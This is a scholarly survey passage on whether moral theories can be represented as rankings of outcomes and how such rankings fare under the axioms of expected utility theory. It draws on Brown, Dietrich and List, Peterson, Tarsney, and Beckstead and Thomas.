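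Satisficing violates dominance. In Brown's example, an act is right if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

| Totals available | Minimum for a right act | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

When 120 is available, 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When it is not, 80 is right although 100 is still available.

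Theodore Sider's *self-other utilitarianism* violates dominance for a different reason. It permits an act that maximizes either everyone's total welfare or the total welfare of everyone except the agent. So if you have a severe headache and a stranger has a mild one, you may take your last aspirin or give it away. Suppose you can choose among (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is your welfare and the second is another person's. You may choose (1, 1), which has the greatest total, or (0, 1), which is equally good for the other person, but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is unavailable, you may choose either remaining world because their totals are equal.

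The cautious person who cannot rank Keep against Help also violates dominance, because she may choose Keep but not Help when Help⁺ is available, and may choose either when it isn't. It seems odd to conclude that her view cannot be written as a ranking, since we derived her choices from one. Brown considers allowing incomplete rankings and counting every maximal world as right. He objects that we could then replace every tie in a ranking with a gap without changing which worlds are maximal. So if exactly one ranking must fit a theory's verdicts, no two distinct worlds can be equally good. This is a serious problem if the ranking must be unique, but not if we only need some ranking that gives the right verdicts. Satisficing passes that weaker test, because we can rank one world below another whenever its total is less than 0.8 times the other's.

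Brown insists on a unique ranking because he treats "the good" as a theoretical term, like "phlogiston". Eighteenth-century chemists used that word for whatever substance burning bodies release, and their theory was false because there is no such substance. Brown lets consequentialists define the good as the one thing whose maximization is necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. Consequentialism is still not a tautology, because there may be no such thing. The definition also helps consequentialism's opponents, who can say that nothing fits the definition instead of saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical.

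### Politeness and cake

Sen gives an everyday example of a rule that no ranking of the options fits. A guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If the slices are big, medium and small, she may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, she must take the small one. Dietrich and List point out that the first verdict requires the medium slice to be at least as good as the small one, while the second requires the small slice to be better. No relation between slices, even an intransitive one, can satisfy both requirements.

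A condition adapted from a theorem of Marcel Richter separates the rules that a relation between options can represent from those it cannot. Suppose x is an option in a given choice and, for every option y in that choice, x is right in some choice that includes y. Then x must be right in the given choice. If a rule meets this condition, we can construct the relation by defining x as at least as good as y whenever x is right in some choice that includes y. Politeness violates the condition because the middle slice is right in the choice from three, where the small slice is also available, but wrong when only those two are available.

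One response is to describe the options more fully. Taking the middle slice from three is a different option from taking it from two, so we can rank the first equal to taking the small slice and the second below it. But if every description includes the whole set of options, each option appears in only one choice. We can then rank all right options equally and all wrong ones below them. This works for any theory, even one with an arbitrary rule that guests may take the biggest slice only on Tuesdays. The ranking only restates the theory's verdicts, so a guest offered four slices must already know which ones she may take before she can rank them.

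The same problem affects rankings of possible worlds, because a world includes the whole context. The number of slices on the plate is part of that context, so taking the middle slice from three and taking it from two lead to different worlds. Dominance may therefore never apply to the cake case if we consider only realistic choices. Brown avoids this by allowing any finite set of worlds as a choice, but it is unclear what it means to choose between a world in which three slices were available and one in which only two were.

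A fuller description need not make the ranking empty. The guest could rank worlds by the general rule that taking the biggest slice on offer is worse than not taking it. This rule gives the right verdicts in both of Sen's cases and extends to any larger number of slices. Broome's restriction, which lets us distinguish outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other, would also exclude many arbitrary descriptions. With either the rule or the restriction, the ranking is informative because we need a reason to treat the outcomes differently.

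### Which properties matter, and how

Dietrich and List leave the slices as they are and put the reasons in a separate part of the model. Their *reason-based representation* specifies which properties matter in each context and how sets of those properties compare. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. Then x is right if N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every available option y. The cake case needs only one relevant property, being the biggest slice on offer, and a rule that having it counts for less than not having it. The middle slice has this property when there are two slices but not when there are three.

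Some properties belong to an option whatever the context, such as being made with chocolate. Others are *relational*, meaning they depend on both the option and the context. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the option itself matter. The total rule is consequentialist in this sense, but politeness and satisficing are not. Satisficing depends on how an option's total compares with the other totals available.

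Relational properties can also explain duties that depend on who is acting. In an example Dietrich and List adapt from Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten people but will spare nine if Jim kills one himself. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. If it also matters whether the chooser does the killing, and this outweighs any number of deaths, Jim should refuse, and the captain will kill all ten. That outcome is then permissible for Jim to choose but not for the captain, because the chooser does the killing only if the captain is the chooser.

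The framework can even explain some judgments that seem to form a cycle. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List assign these options total welfares of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Choosing between two options at a time, many people would save the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. Dietrich and List explain this by adding a property of disrespect, which an option has if someone would lose far more from it than anyone would lose from an alternative. Here, saving the billions has this property only when we could save the young person's life instead. We get all three judgments if options without the property always outweigh options with it, and we otherwise compare total welfare. The comparison of properties is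 transitive even though the choices look cyclic. When all three options are available, we should save the 10,000.

Larry Temkin, whose work inspired the example, takes such cases to show that betterness itself is intransitive. Dietrich and List's version shows that we can accept the judgments without accepting his conclusion, but only if disrespect is a reason in its own right and not just a label for the troublesome choice.

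The framework can also become empty. If "being the middle slice, chosen from three" may count as a relevant property, every set of verdicts has a reason-based representation. Dietrich and List therefore require the theorist to decide which properties could matter before checking whether the verdicts fit. Their approach still has an advantage over a bare ranking, because it separates the verdicts from the reasons for them, while a ranking shows only that one slice is better than another.

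### From an order to a scale

A ranking of outcomes may match a theory's verdicts without showing how much better one outcome is than another. Peterson argues that consequentialists also need cardinal values, which do show this. They need them to calculate averages if they judge acts by how acts of the same kind usually turn out, expected values if they do not know what will happen, and sums if they are planning a series of decisions.

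Peterson credits Graham Oddie and Peter Milne with the only earlier attempt he knows of to provide such values for every moral theory. In 1991 they considered theories that sort acts into finitely many categories, such as forbidden and permissible. According to Peterson, they proved that if the axioms of expected utility hold for consequences, every such theory has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts and values each act by its objective expected utility. An act is in the highest category if and only if no alternative has a greater value.

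Peterson objects that defenders of rights and duties may reject the assumptions. If every consequence has a real number as its value, then any two consequences are comparable, which someone who believes in moral dilemmas may deny. It also follows that no consequence is infinitely worse than another, which someone who believes in absolute rights may deny. Theorists can use vectors instead of single numbers, but they then have to give up part of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. This affects risky choices, which the next section covers.

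Peterson's own proposal uses a theorem that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. He assumes that we are never quite certain about the moral status of a real act. Suppose you think you promised a librarian to return a book today. You might be 99 percent sure that you ought to return it, with a 1 percent chance that you made no such promise and may keep it. Peterson assigns each available act a probability of having the highest moral status.

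Luce's theorem turns such probabilities into a scale if the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is available. Each option x then has a positive number v(x), and its probability of coming out on top in a set A is

P(x, A) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summing over every y in A.

Only the unit is arbitrary, so ratios are meaningful. If returning the book has 99 times the probability that keeping it has, then returning it also has 99 times the value. The simplest form of the theorem requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it depends on the assumption that some moral doubt always remains.

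But the resulting numbers seem to measure confidence rather than moral importance. You might be 99 percent sure that you ought to return a book and equally sure that you ought to pull a drowning stranger out of a river. The ratio between acting and not acting is the same in both cases, although failing to rescue the stranger would be far worse. An expected value calculated from these numbers would not reflect that difference.

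The cake example is also a problem for the requirement of constant odds. If the middle and small slices are equally likely to be right when there are three slices, but the small one is almost certainly right when there are two, the odds between them have changed. Peterson can reply that these are different acts, because he defines an act by the state in which it begins as well as by its result. He must then say how finely acts can be distinguished without making the theory empty.

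Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, ask whether standard decision theory favors consequentialism. They argue that it can accommodate plausible versions of other ethical theories, but that some versions fit less easily, so it may not be neutral. Even a model that gives the right verdicts may misrepresent why people accept a theory and how they think when they apply it.

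Lazar can accept that loss, because he wants only to extend a theory of duties to cases with imperfect information. He finds a ranking that matches the theory's verdicts when the facts are known, then applies decision theory to that ranking. But these verdicts fix at most an order of outcomes, and as McCarthy showed in his objection to Parfit and Scheffler, an order of outcomes does not determine how to rank prospects. Lazar therefore also needs judgments about how much worse it is to break one duty than another, which he cannot get from verdicts about cases without risk.

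### Does agreement in verdicts mean agreement in theory?

Dreier thinks that if a ranking matches a moral theory in every possible case, the theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Portmore, in a passage that Dietrich and List quote, replies that moral theories must also specify what makes acts right, so two theories can agree about every act and still be distinct.

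Dietrich and List compare this to a dispute about science. Two theories may predict the same observations but explain them differently. People who see theories only as tools for organizing observations will think the choice between the two matters little, while scientific realists think at most one of the explanations is true.

Ethical egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for herself, can be described in two ways. We can say that Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Ben's matters when Ben is choosing, or that the agent's own welfare matters in every choice. These descriptions seem to differ only in how they state the theory. Dietrich and List show that any theory with a reason-based representation has one in which the same properties are relevant in every context, though some of those properties may have to be relational.

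Differences in how theories explain rightness are harder to dismiss, because they affect how people would respond to new beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills us to maximize pleasure. She agrees with the utilitarian about every act. But if she became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to conclude that torturing them is right, while the utilitarian would not.

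E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that broken promises are bad, if at all, because it is wrong to break them, and not the other way round, as consequentialists hold. Christopher Howard raises a related objection about killing. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks the sixth person's value makes killing them wrong, and that consequentialists must appeal instead to your self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean. Consequentialists can answer that the victim's value explains why you ought to prefer not to kill, and that this preference explains why killing is wrong. This answer is consistent, but if the victim's value is already a sufficient reason not to kill, it is unclear what the appeal to preferences adds.

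Theories other than consequentialism can also absorb their rivals. According to Paul Hurley and Benjamin Sachs, we can "Kantianize" theories in the same way. Suppose Kantianism says that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximizes pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts. Peterson denies that rival theories can absorb consequentialism, because standard versions of them forbid murdering a friend whatever the consequences. But his comparison is uneven, because he lets the consequentialist choose any ranking of outcomes while holding the rival theories to their usual content.

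Hurley and Mark Schroeder question the reasons for preferring the consequentialist version of a theory. Hurley accepts that the claim that one may always do the morally best act is compelling, but notes that almost every theory agrees with it. The claim that one may always bring about the best outcome is more distinctive, but someone who thinks Abe must keep his promise even if breaking it would lead to the best outcome will reject it. Ranking outcomes relative to Abe restores the verdict that he must keep his promise. But Schroeder objects that "better relative to Abe" is a philosopher's technical notion, so we cannot have found claims about it compelling before we had a theory.

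Dreier would reply that we have no concept of a good outcome apart from what we ought to choose. Professor Procrastinate's case counts against this. Actualists and possibilists agree on how her three outcomes rank but disagree about whether she ought to accept the student's request. They could not disagree in this way if ranking outcomes were the same as deciding what to do.

Portmore explains the relative ranking in more familiar terms, as the order in which the agent ought to prefer the worlds. The ranking is then more than a restatement of the theory's verdicts about which acts are right, but it can also conflict with them. A father might think that he ought to report his daughter to the police, and also that he ought to prefer the world in which he does not. If right acts are those whose outcomes one ought to prefer, he must revise one of these judgments. He avoids the conflict if the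 ranking has no meaning apart from the verdicts, but then he cannot use it to explain why he ought to report her.

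## What happens when a moral ranking breaks one of the axioms?

For each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a moral view that violates it. No single utility function can represent such a view by expected value. Theorists can usually use lists or sets of utility functions instead, or another kind of function, but each of these alternatives has drawbacks.

### Promises that always come first

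Suppose we give promises lexical priority under risk as well as under certainty. We then rank prospects by the probability that the agent keeps her promise, and use expected total welfare only to break ties. Consider a gamble that gives Keep with probability *q* and otherwise Neither. Any *q* above 0 makes the gamble better than Help for certain, so continuity fails and we cannot assign Help a utility.

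A promise with a large but finite weight does not cause this problem. If keeping it adds *k* to total welfare, Keep has a value of 17 + *k*, which is more than Help's 33 when *k* is above 16. The gamble then ties with Help when

*q*(17 + *k*) + 9(1 − *q*) = 33, so *q* = 24 / (8 + *k*).

*q* is 3/4 when *k* is 24 and 1/100 when *k* is 2,392. It never reaches zero, however large *k* is. But a finite weight also means that the agent should break her promise if Ben and Cy would gain enough.

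In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed how to represent a ranking that satisfies every axiom except continuity. We give each world a vector instead of a single number, take the expected value of each entry, and compare the results lexically. Some rankings need infinitely many entries, but the promise-first ranking needs only two. The first is 1 if the agent keeps her promise and 0 if not, and the second is total welfare. The prospects below run from worst to best.

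| Prospect | Chance of keeping the promise | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Help for certain | 0 | 33 |
| One in a million chance of Keep, otherwise Neither | 0.000001 | 9.000008 |
| Even chance of Keep or Neither | 0.5 | 13 |
| Even chance of Keep or Help | 0.5 | 25 |

Under certainty, the second entry, welfare, often decides the ranking, because in many pairs of worlds the agent keeps the same promises. Under risk, however, welfare hardly ever matters, because almost any two acts differ at least slightly in how likely they are to lead to a broken promise. If stopping to help Ben on the way to Ann's house raises the chance of missing Ann by one in a billion, the agent must drive on, whatever Ben needs.

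Infinite utilities are even less helpful. Colyvan, Cox and Steele represent an absolute duty by giving an outcome a utility of +∞ if the act fulfills the duty and −∞ if the act violates it. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of violating a duty, and no chance of fulfilling one, then has the same expected utility as an act certain to violate it. If an act has some chance of each, its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Hausner's vectors avoid both results, since they distinguish a small risk of wrongdoing from a large one.

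### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

An absolutist might hold instead that a prohibition applies only if the probability of violating it is above some threshold. Smith and Jackson (2006) raise a problem for this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Tarsney gives a version of their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Under your moral theory, you must kill a deliberate attacker to defend others, but you are absolutely forbidden to kill someone who threatens them innocently. You don't know whether either skier realizes what he is doing.

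Suppose the threshold is a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 8 percent chance of being innocent. On the threshold view, you ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent, so you ought not to shoot both. The view therefore violates *agglomeration*, the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

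Tarsney replies that absolutists should assess each choice separately, because they already refuse to trade one violation for another. A theory that forbids telling one lie now to avoid telling five later does not add up wrongs across choices. Whether you may shoot both skiers then depends only on whether you may shoot each of them. Smith and Jackson also imagine hitting both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney says you would still be making two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. But if one bullet for both is your only option, you make just one choice, and its risk exceeds the threshold. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

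Finite weights avoid the problem. If killing an innocent person has a finite disvalue D, and saving ten people has a value S, shooting one skier has a positive expected value when S is greater than 0.08D. The same condition applies to shooting both. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives deontologists a reason to accept such weights by treating utility as a measure of how strongly reasons, which can include duties, support an outcome. But if D is finite, a large enough benefit justifies killing someone who is certainly innocent. Many philosophers who believe in duties would accept that because they are not absolutists, but an absolutist would have to give up absolutism to accept it.

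Another objection is that thresholds are arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a 27 percent risk of breaking a promise should be acceptable if a 28 percent risk is forbidden. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. In his example, you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. If you made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If you did promise, painting is worth +∞ and going to the game is worth −∞.

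Let *p* be the probability that you promised. Painting is worth at least 20 with probability *p*, and the game is worth at least 20 with probability 1 − *p*. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every other level of value, and more likely to reach some, so it dominates the game if and only if *p* is at least ½. The threshold is lower if you might not enjoy the game. For example, if your team has a one-third chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10, painting dominates once *p* reaches 0.4.

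This is less arbitrary than choosing a number, but it sets the same threshold for every duty. Half seems a tolerable threshold for a promise to paint a house, but surely a judge may not sentence someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that other principles could require more caution. The derivation also assumes that fulfilling a duty is infinitely good. If painting were worth only 5 even when you had promised, the game would have the better chance of being worth 20 unless you were certain that you had promised, so painting would dominate only in that case. The assumption is odd for prohibitions, since an afternoon in which you kill no one does not seem infinitely good.

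### Tiny chances of enormous value

Continuity excludes infinite weights, but a similar problem arises with very large finite ones. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night, because your ticket for 10^50,000 years had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

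Each swap seems to be an improvement, but the last ticket seems worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how good prospects are must have one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness*: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite payoff such that a chance of it with that probability is better than the smaller payoff for certain.
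- *Timidity*: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall in the chance of getting it that no increase in the payoff could make up for.
- *Non-transitivity*: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, we can start with a guaranteed payoff and repeatedly lower its probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better. Finitely many steps can reach any positive probability, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

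If we rank prospects by expected value, the theory is reckless when value has no upper limit and timid when it has one. Total welfare has no upper limit, so ranking by expected total welfare is reckless. We could make the theory timid by valuing a world with total welfare *t* at *t*/(*t* + 100), which never reaches 1. But then which act is better can depend on the welfare of people whom nobody can affect. Suppose we can produce 100 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. If there is no other welfare in the world, the certain option has a value of 0.5 and the gamble an expected value of about 0.45. If there are already 1,000 units on a distant planet, the certain option has a value of about 0.917 and the gamble about 0.931, so the gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories in general have implausible implications of this sort.

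We could also ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a trillion. This is timid too, because a slight fall in a probability just above the limit makes the payoff count for nothing, however large it is.

Recklessness has problems too. Suppose a fair coin is certain to land heads eventually, and if it first does so on toss number *n*, 2ⁿ happy people will come into existence. Each possible number of tosses adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble better than the certainty of any finite population, including every population the gamble could produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with plausible dominance principles even without expected utility theory. They also argue that anyone who handles uncertainty about axiologies by expected utility, as Riedener's theorem requires, must be reckless if she has any confidence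 at all in a reckless axiology.

### Rankings with gaps

Theorists give up completeness more readily than any other axiom. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He showed that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function agrees with every comparison in an incomplete ranking, so that if one prospect is better than another, it has a higher expected utility. The converse fails, because the function also ranks pairs that the original ranking leaves unranked.

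To represent the gaps as well, we need a set of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if a ranking is a preorder and satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if L has at least as high an expected utility as M on every function in U.

Suppose an agent thinks that keeping a promise is worth between 0 and 24 units of welfare, but can't be more precise. Keep then has a value between 17 and 41, so she cannot rank it against Help, which has a value of 33. She can still make some comparisons under risk. A gamble with probability *q* of Keep, and otherwise Neither, has an expected value of at most 9 + 32*q*. Help is therefore better than the gamble when *q* is at most ¾, and the two are unranked when *q* is higher. At exactly ¾, Help counts as better because it is at least as good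 on every function and better on most of them.

The cautious person from the first section has more gaps, because one of the two rankings she consults is lexical. If *q* is above 0, even one in a million, the gamble is better than Help on the promise-first ranking but worse by expected total welfare, so she cannot rank the two. To represent her view, we need two rows of numbers. One row contains the chance of keeping the promise followed by expected total welfare, and the other contains only expected total welfare. One prospect is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on both rows, with each row compared lexically. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the individual preorder in their theory satisfies a strong form of independence, the overall ranking has a representation of this kind, though the table of numbers may be infinite. Completeness reduces the table to one row,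 and a continuity condition reduces it, apart from a technicality, to one column, so a single number is enough when both hold.

### Taking the sugar

Gaps also make it harder to say how someone should choose under risk. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) describe Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and adding $1,000 to the salary of one does not make it better than the other. Suppose a fair coin decides which career goes in which of two envelopes, and someone then adds $1,000 a year to the career in the left envelope. Should Patricia take that envelope?

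Caspar Hare introduced puzzles of this form in 2010, and philosophers call them *opaque sweetening* cases. The left envelope gives Patricia an even chance of each improved career, and the right one an even chance of each ordinary career, so the left envelope stochastically dominates the right. Yet she knows that, however the coin landed, the career in the left envelope is no better than the one in the right. Some philosophers conclude that she may take either. Hare thinks that she should take the left envelope. The set of utility functions supports this view, because on every function in the set the two improved careers have a greater total utility than the two ordinary ones.

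Tarsney and colleagues think that the argument for allowing either envelope relies on too strong a principle. The principle compares only the careers that the two envelopes would contain given the same coin result. It ignores the fact that an improved artist's career is better than the ordinary artist's career that the right envelope might contain. Lederman proposes a weaker principle, *Negative Dominance*, which says that one prospect is better than another only if at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second. This principle does not conflict with stochastic dominance in Patricia's case, because each improved career is better than its ordinary version.

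Even this principle conflicts with standard ways of handling gaps. In Lederman's example, someone wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She can't compare what she has now with gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or with gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A gamble with an even chance of each trade gives her an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If she is neutral about risk, the gamble should be better than what she has. But neither outcome is better than what she has, so Negative Dominance implies that the gamble isn't either.

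The gamble is a gain on every utility function in the set. If apples have a weight *w* anywhere from 0 to 1, and oranges have a weight 1 − *w*, the first trade is worth 6*w* − 2 and the second is worth 4 − 6*w*. Each trade is a gain on some functions and a loss on others, but their average is 1 on every function. Holding that anything between two unranked trades must also be unranked would avoid the conflict, but it would force her to rank at least one of the original trades, even if she treats apples and oranges in exactly the same way. This is because a gain of one apple and one orange is halfway between the trades and is clearly an improvement.

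Lederman shows that dropping neutrality about risk does not solve the problem, because Negative Dominance is inconsistent with independence given natural assumptions about where the gaps lie. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but weakens independence.

Tarsney and colleagues use the principle to argue against gaps. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which of two people gets an artist's life, *a*, and which gets a banker's life, *b*. In the other, both people get *a*⁺, a slightly improved artist's life, if the coin lands heads, and both get *b* if it lands tails.

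| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different lives | *a*, *b* | *b*, *a* |
| Same life | *a*⁺, *a*⁺ | *b*, *b* |

The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so by a weak form of ex ante Pareto it is better overall. But if *a*⁺ and *b* are incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery seems better than any outcome of the first. Negative Dominance then implies that the second lottery is not better. If we keep both principles, we must deny that the lives are incomparable. Similar arguments apply to incomparability between larger and smaller populations, and between total welfare and equality.

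Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for a defender of gaps is to reject Negative Dominance. Suppose a gap means that it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct. If *a*⁺ is better than *b* on one of them, the heads outcome of the second lottery is better than both outcomes of the first. If *b* is better than *a*⁺, the tails outcome is better than both. Negative Dominance fails on this account because every ranking makes some outcome of the second lottery better, but not always the same one. This response is less convincing to someone who thinks that gaps are real features of value rather than indeterminacy about which complete ranking is correct.

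### Tossing a coin for a medicine

Diamond's 1967 example concerns a good that two people cannot share. Suppose Ann and Ben equally need the same dose of medicine, and half a dose is useless. The world in which Ann gets the dose and the world in which Ben gets it are equally good, so by independence a coin toss between them is exactly as good as giving the medicine to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

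The rule that adds up the square roots of people's expected welfare represents this judgment. If whoever gets the medicine has a welfare of 1 and the other person has 0, the sum is 1 when either person is certain to get it and about 1.41 when each has an even chance. But after the agent tosses the coin and Ann wins, giving Ann the medicine has a value of 1, while tossing again has a value of about 1.41. If the agent consults only this ranking of the prospects ahead, the agent will keep tossing and never give anybody the medicine.

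She should stop, because Ben has already had his chance. Broome replies by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. If the agent gives Ann the medicine without a toss, she treats Ben unfairly, and that unfairness makes the resulting world worse. If she tosses the coin, neither possible result contains that unfairness. So we are no longer comparing A with a gamble between A and B, and preferring the toss does not violate independence. A second toss has no advantage, since it is already fair for Ann to get the medicine after winning one fair toss.

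The reply is plausible, since someone who loses without a chance has a complaint about what actually happened. But it requires outcomes to contain information about the prospects that led to them. A toss that gives Ben a 1 percent chance seems less fair than one that gives him 50 percent, so we need different outcomes for different chances. Under Broome's restriction on distinguishing outcomes, we must also decide whether fairness matters before we can apply the axiom.

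In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, H. Orri Stefánsson includes the information about chances in the formal model. He extends Jeffrey's decision theory so that the desirability of what actually happens can depend on what could have happened instead. In the medicine example, we can represent each outcome as a pair, with the person who gets the medicine first and the person who would have got it had the coin landed the other way second.

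| Act | If heads | If tails | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | (Ann, Ben) | (Ben, Ann) | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | (Ann, Ann) | (Ann, Ann) | 0.8 |

We then calculate an expected value over pairs in the usual way, and the toss comes out better. If the value of a pair were the sum of separate values for its two entries, and we treated Ann and Ben alike, every pair would have the same value, and so would both acts. Diamond's judgment therefore requires the two entries to interact, so that Ann's getting the medicine is better when Ben would have got it otherwise.

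Stefánsson calls views of this kind *modal consequentialism*. They explain why fair chances matter even if the loser has no feelings about them. But someone who thinks a mere possibility does Ben no good can reject the interaction, and the model does not show that she is wrong. She can accept, as generalized utilitarians do, that the toss and the gift are equally good.

### From torture to a hangnail

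Larry Temkin uses *spectrum arguments* to challenge transitivity. Each step in his sequence from torture to a hangnail seems to make things worse, so transitivity implies that the hangnail is worse than the torture, but many people judge the opposite. Temkin thinks we should keep these judgments and give up transitivity. He holds that duration decides between pains of similar intensity, but not between torture and a hangnail.

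The main reply is that transitivity is more certain than the claim that *every* step makes things worse, so that claim must be false of at least one step, even if we cannot tell which. For example, suppose a pain of intensity *i* that lasts *t* years has a badness of *i* · *t*/(*t* + 1), which stays below *i* however long the pain lasts. Suppose also that each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and makes the pain last ten times as long.

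| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 90 | 20 | 85.7 |
| 81 | 200 | 80.6 |
| 72.9 | 2,000 | 72.9 |

The first step makes things worse, but each later one makes them better, and a hangnail of intensity 1 never reaches a badness above 1. If we cut the intensity by less at each step, more of the early steps make things worse, but later steps still eventually make them better. The drawback is that at some point no increase in duration can make up for a slight fall in intensity, which has the same structure as timidity. One can also accept the conclusion, as the total rule requires, and attribute its apparent implausibility to our inability to imagine how much a very long series of mild pains adds up to.

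Beckstead and Thomas note that their own argument is a spectrum argument that varies probability instead of intensity. They think this makes it harder to resist, because wellbeing has a mysterious structure that might contain a hidden boundary, whereas no natural boundary separates high probabilities from low ones.

Lazar describes another challenge to transitivity, from Frances Kamm. It is permissible to go golfing rather than save a drowning child at great personal risk, and to save the child rather than keep an appointment, but not to go golfing rather than keep the appointment. So "permissible rather than" is not transitive, but betterness still can be. Suppose keeping the appointment is better than golfing, the rescue is unranked against both, and an agent may choose any option that is not worse than the alternative. All three verdicts then follow from a ranking that is transitive but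 incomplete.

Someone who accepts a cycle can still represent the ranking with numbers, but must assign them to pairs of worlds instead of single worlds. In a theory that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s, φ(x, y) is positive if x is better than y and negative if x is worse, and we compare prospects by averaging φ over their possible outcomes. Suppose x is better than y, y is better than z and z is better than x, with φ equal to 1 in each case. Each world is worse than one of the others, but none is better than a gamble that gives each a one-third chance. When we compare the gamble with x, for example, φ has equal chances of being 0, −1 and +1, which average to zero. The agent can therefore choose the gamble without passing up anything better. But once she knows which world resulted, she should have preferred one of the others.

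### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests that choices under risk may only have to avoid stochastically dominated options. This requirement is much weaker than expected utility theory. It allows an agent to be cautious or bold about risk, and it permits the preferences in Allais's example, which violate independence. It excludes Diamond's preference for tossing the coin, unless we count fairness as part of the outcome, because if A and B are equally good, the toss and the gift have the same chance of reaching every level of value.

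The obvious objection is that the requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent has an even chance of reaching Ben and Cy in time, and we measure value by total welfare. Keeping her promise gives 17 for certain, while setting out gives 33 if she reaches them in time and 9 if she doesn't. Neither option dominates the other, because keeping the promise is more likely to produce at least 17 and setting out is more likely to produce at least 33. This would be true even if her chance of success were 99 percent.

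Tarsney's answer is that the agent is also uncertain about everything her choice does not affect. If she cares about the total value of the world, she should add this background value to what her own act produces. Suppose that her probabilities for the background are highest at some middle level and fall by a third with every 8 units of distance from it, in either direction. Now consider the chance that the world's total ends up below some very low level:

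1. If she sets out and succeeds, the total is 16 higher than if she keeps her promise. The background would have to be 16 units worse to bring the total below that level, so the chance of this is ⅔ · ⅔ = 4/9 of what it would have been.
2. If she sets out and fails, the total is 8 lower, so the chance is 3/2 of what it would have been.
3. At even odds, the average of 4/9 and 3/2 is 35/36. Setting out therefore makes a very low total slightly less likely.

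Setting out also gives her a better chance of reaching each higher level, so it stochastically dominates keeping the promise. This depends on her uncertainty being spread widely enough. If the probabilities fell by half with every 8 units, the average would be 9/8, and setting out would not dominate. Tarsney proves more generally that an option with a greater expected value dominates its rival if there is enough background uncertainty.

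The same reasoning limits the influence of tiny probabilities. Suppose success would do enormous good but has only a small probability *p*. Success can at best reduce the chance of a very low total to zero, while failure still raises it by half. On average, the chance is therefore multiplied by at least (1 − *p*) · 3/2, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is below ⅓. The agent may then keep her promise, however many people she might have helped. If her probabilities for the background fell by only 1 percent with every 8 units, the limit on *p* would be 1 percent. So she often has to maximize expected value when the probabilities are moderate, but she may turn down the devil's later offers.

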